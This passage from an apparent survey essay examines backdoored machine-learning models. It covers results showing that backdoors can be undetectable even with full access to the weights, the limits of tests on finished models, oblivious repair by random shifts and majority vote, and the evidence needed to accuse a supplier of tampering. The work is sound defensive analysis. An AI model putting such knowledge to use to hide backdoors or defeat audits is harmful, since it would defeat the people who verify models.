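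Bogdanov and colleagues go furthest in separating how a model was made from what it computes. They study deep networks that take whole-number inputs. The first layer is random and fixed, and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The backdoor is a secret change that can shift an input far while barely changing the output, the opposite of what the transport criterion is meant to detect. Backdoored and honest models are so close in total variation distance that no test can reliably separate them, even with all the weights and unlimited computing time. If the distance were 0.05, a test that flagged 5% of honest models could flag at most 10% of backdoored ones.

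Models of this kind without a backdoor also have pairs of inputs with nearly identical outputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The difference is that the maker of a backdoored model knows a change that produces such pairs, and can prove it by revealing the secret. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that developers could use the same method to prove that a model is theirs.

### Evidence of tampering and evidence of harm

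A defender may reply that origin doesn't matter. If a sticker makes a car's software read a stop sign as a speed limit, the car is dangerous whether an attacker or carelessly collected data is responsible. Khaddaj and colleagues argue for looking at the strongest feature first on the same grounds.

This is a good reason to report natural backdoors, but it changes what the examiner has to prove. To show that a model is dangerous, the examiner needs triggered inputs, people's judgment of the correct output, and a success rate measured under conditions an attacker could create. The examiner doesn't need the class separation. If the new output is correct, as it is for an octagon with a new symbol, there is no harm to report.

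Showing that a model is *safe* is much harder. Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 results imply that, to anyone without the backdoor key, a classifier with no adversarial examples can be indistinguishable from one in which every input has an adversarial example. So an efficient search that finds no harmful response can't rule one out.

One way around this is to repair every model without trying to detect a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, a user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many random choices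 of u is almost always correct.

The vote works because addition has a known structure. The paper's guarantees likewise require the correct answers to nearly follow a linear formula, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules, and the labels of photographs probably don't. Averaging a model's outputs over noisy copies of an input applies more widely, but it works only if most nearby inputs still get the right output. An attacker can make the model wrong on all the inputs near a chosen one, and a trigger may move inputs farther than the noise does.

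Accusing a supplier of tampering requires evidence about how the model was made, such as the training data, records of who added which pictures, the code, or a trigger or key the supplier holds. A customer could also demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier followed an agreed training procedure, though the 2022 constructions show that the proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training. If the training procedure is known, comparing the model with trusted reference models can add statistical evidence.

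A test on the finished model can still raise suspicion if the examiner knows how often backdoored and clean models of that kind produce that result. Ordinary software offers little hope of a shortcut, because people still find the vast majority of real-world backdoors by laborious manual analysis, according to *Backdoors* (Thomas and Francillon, 2018).
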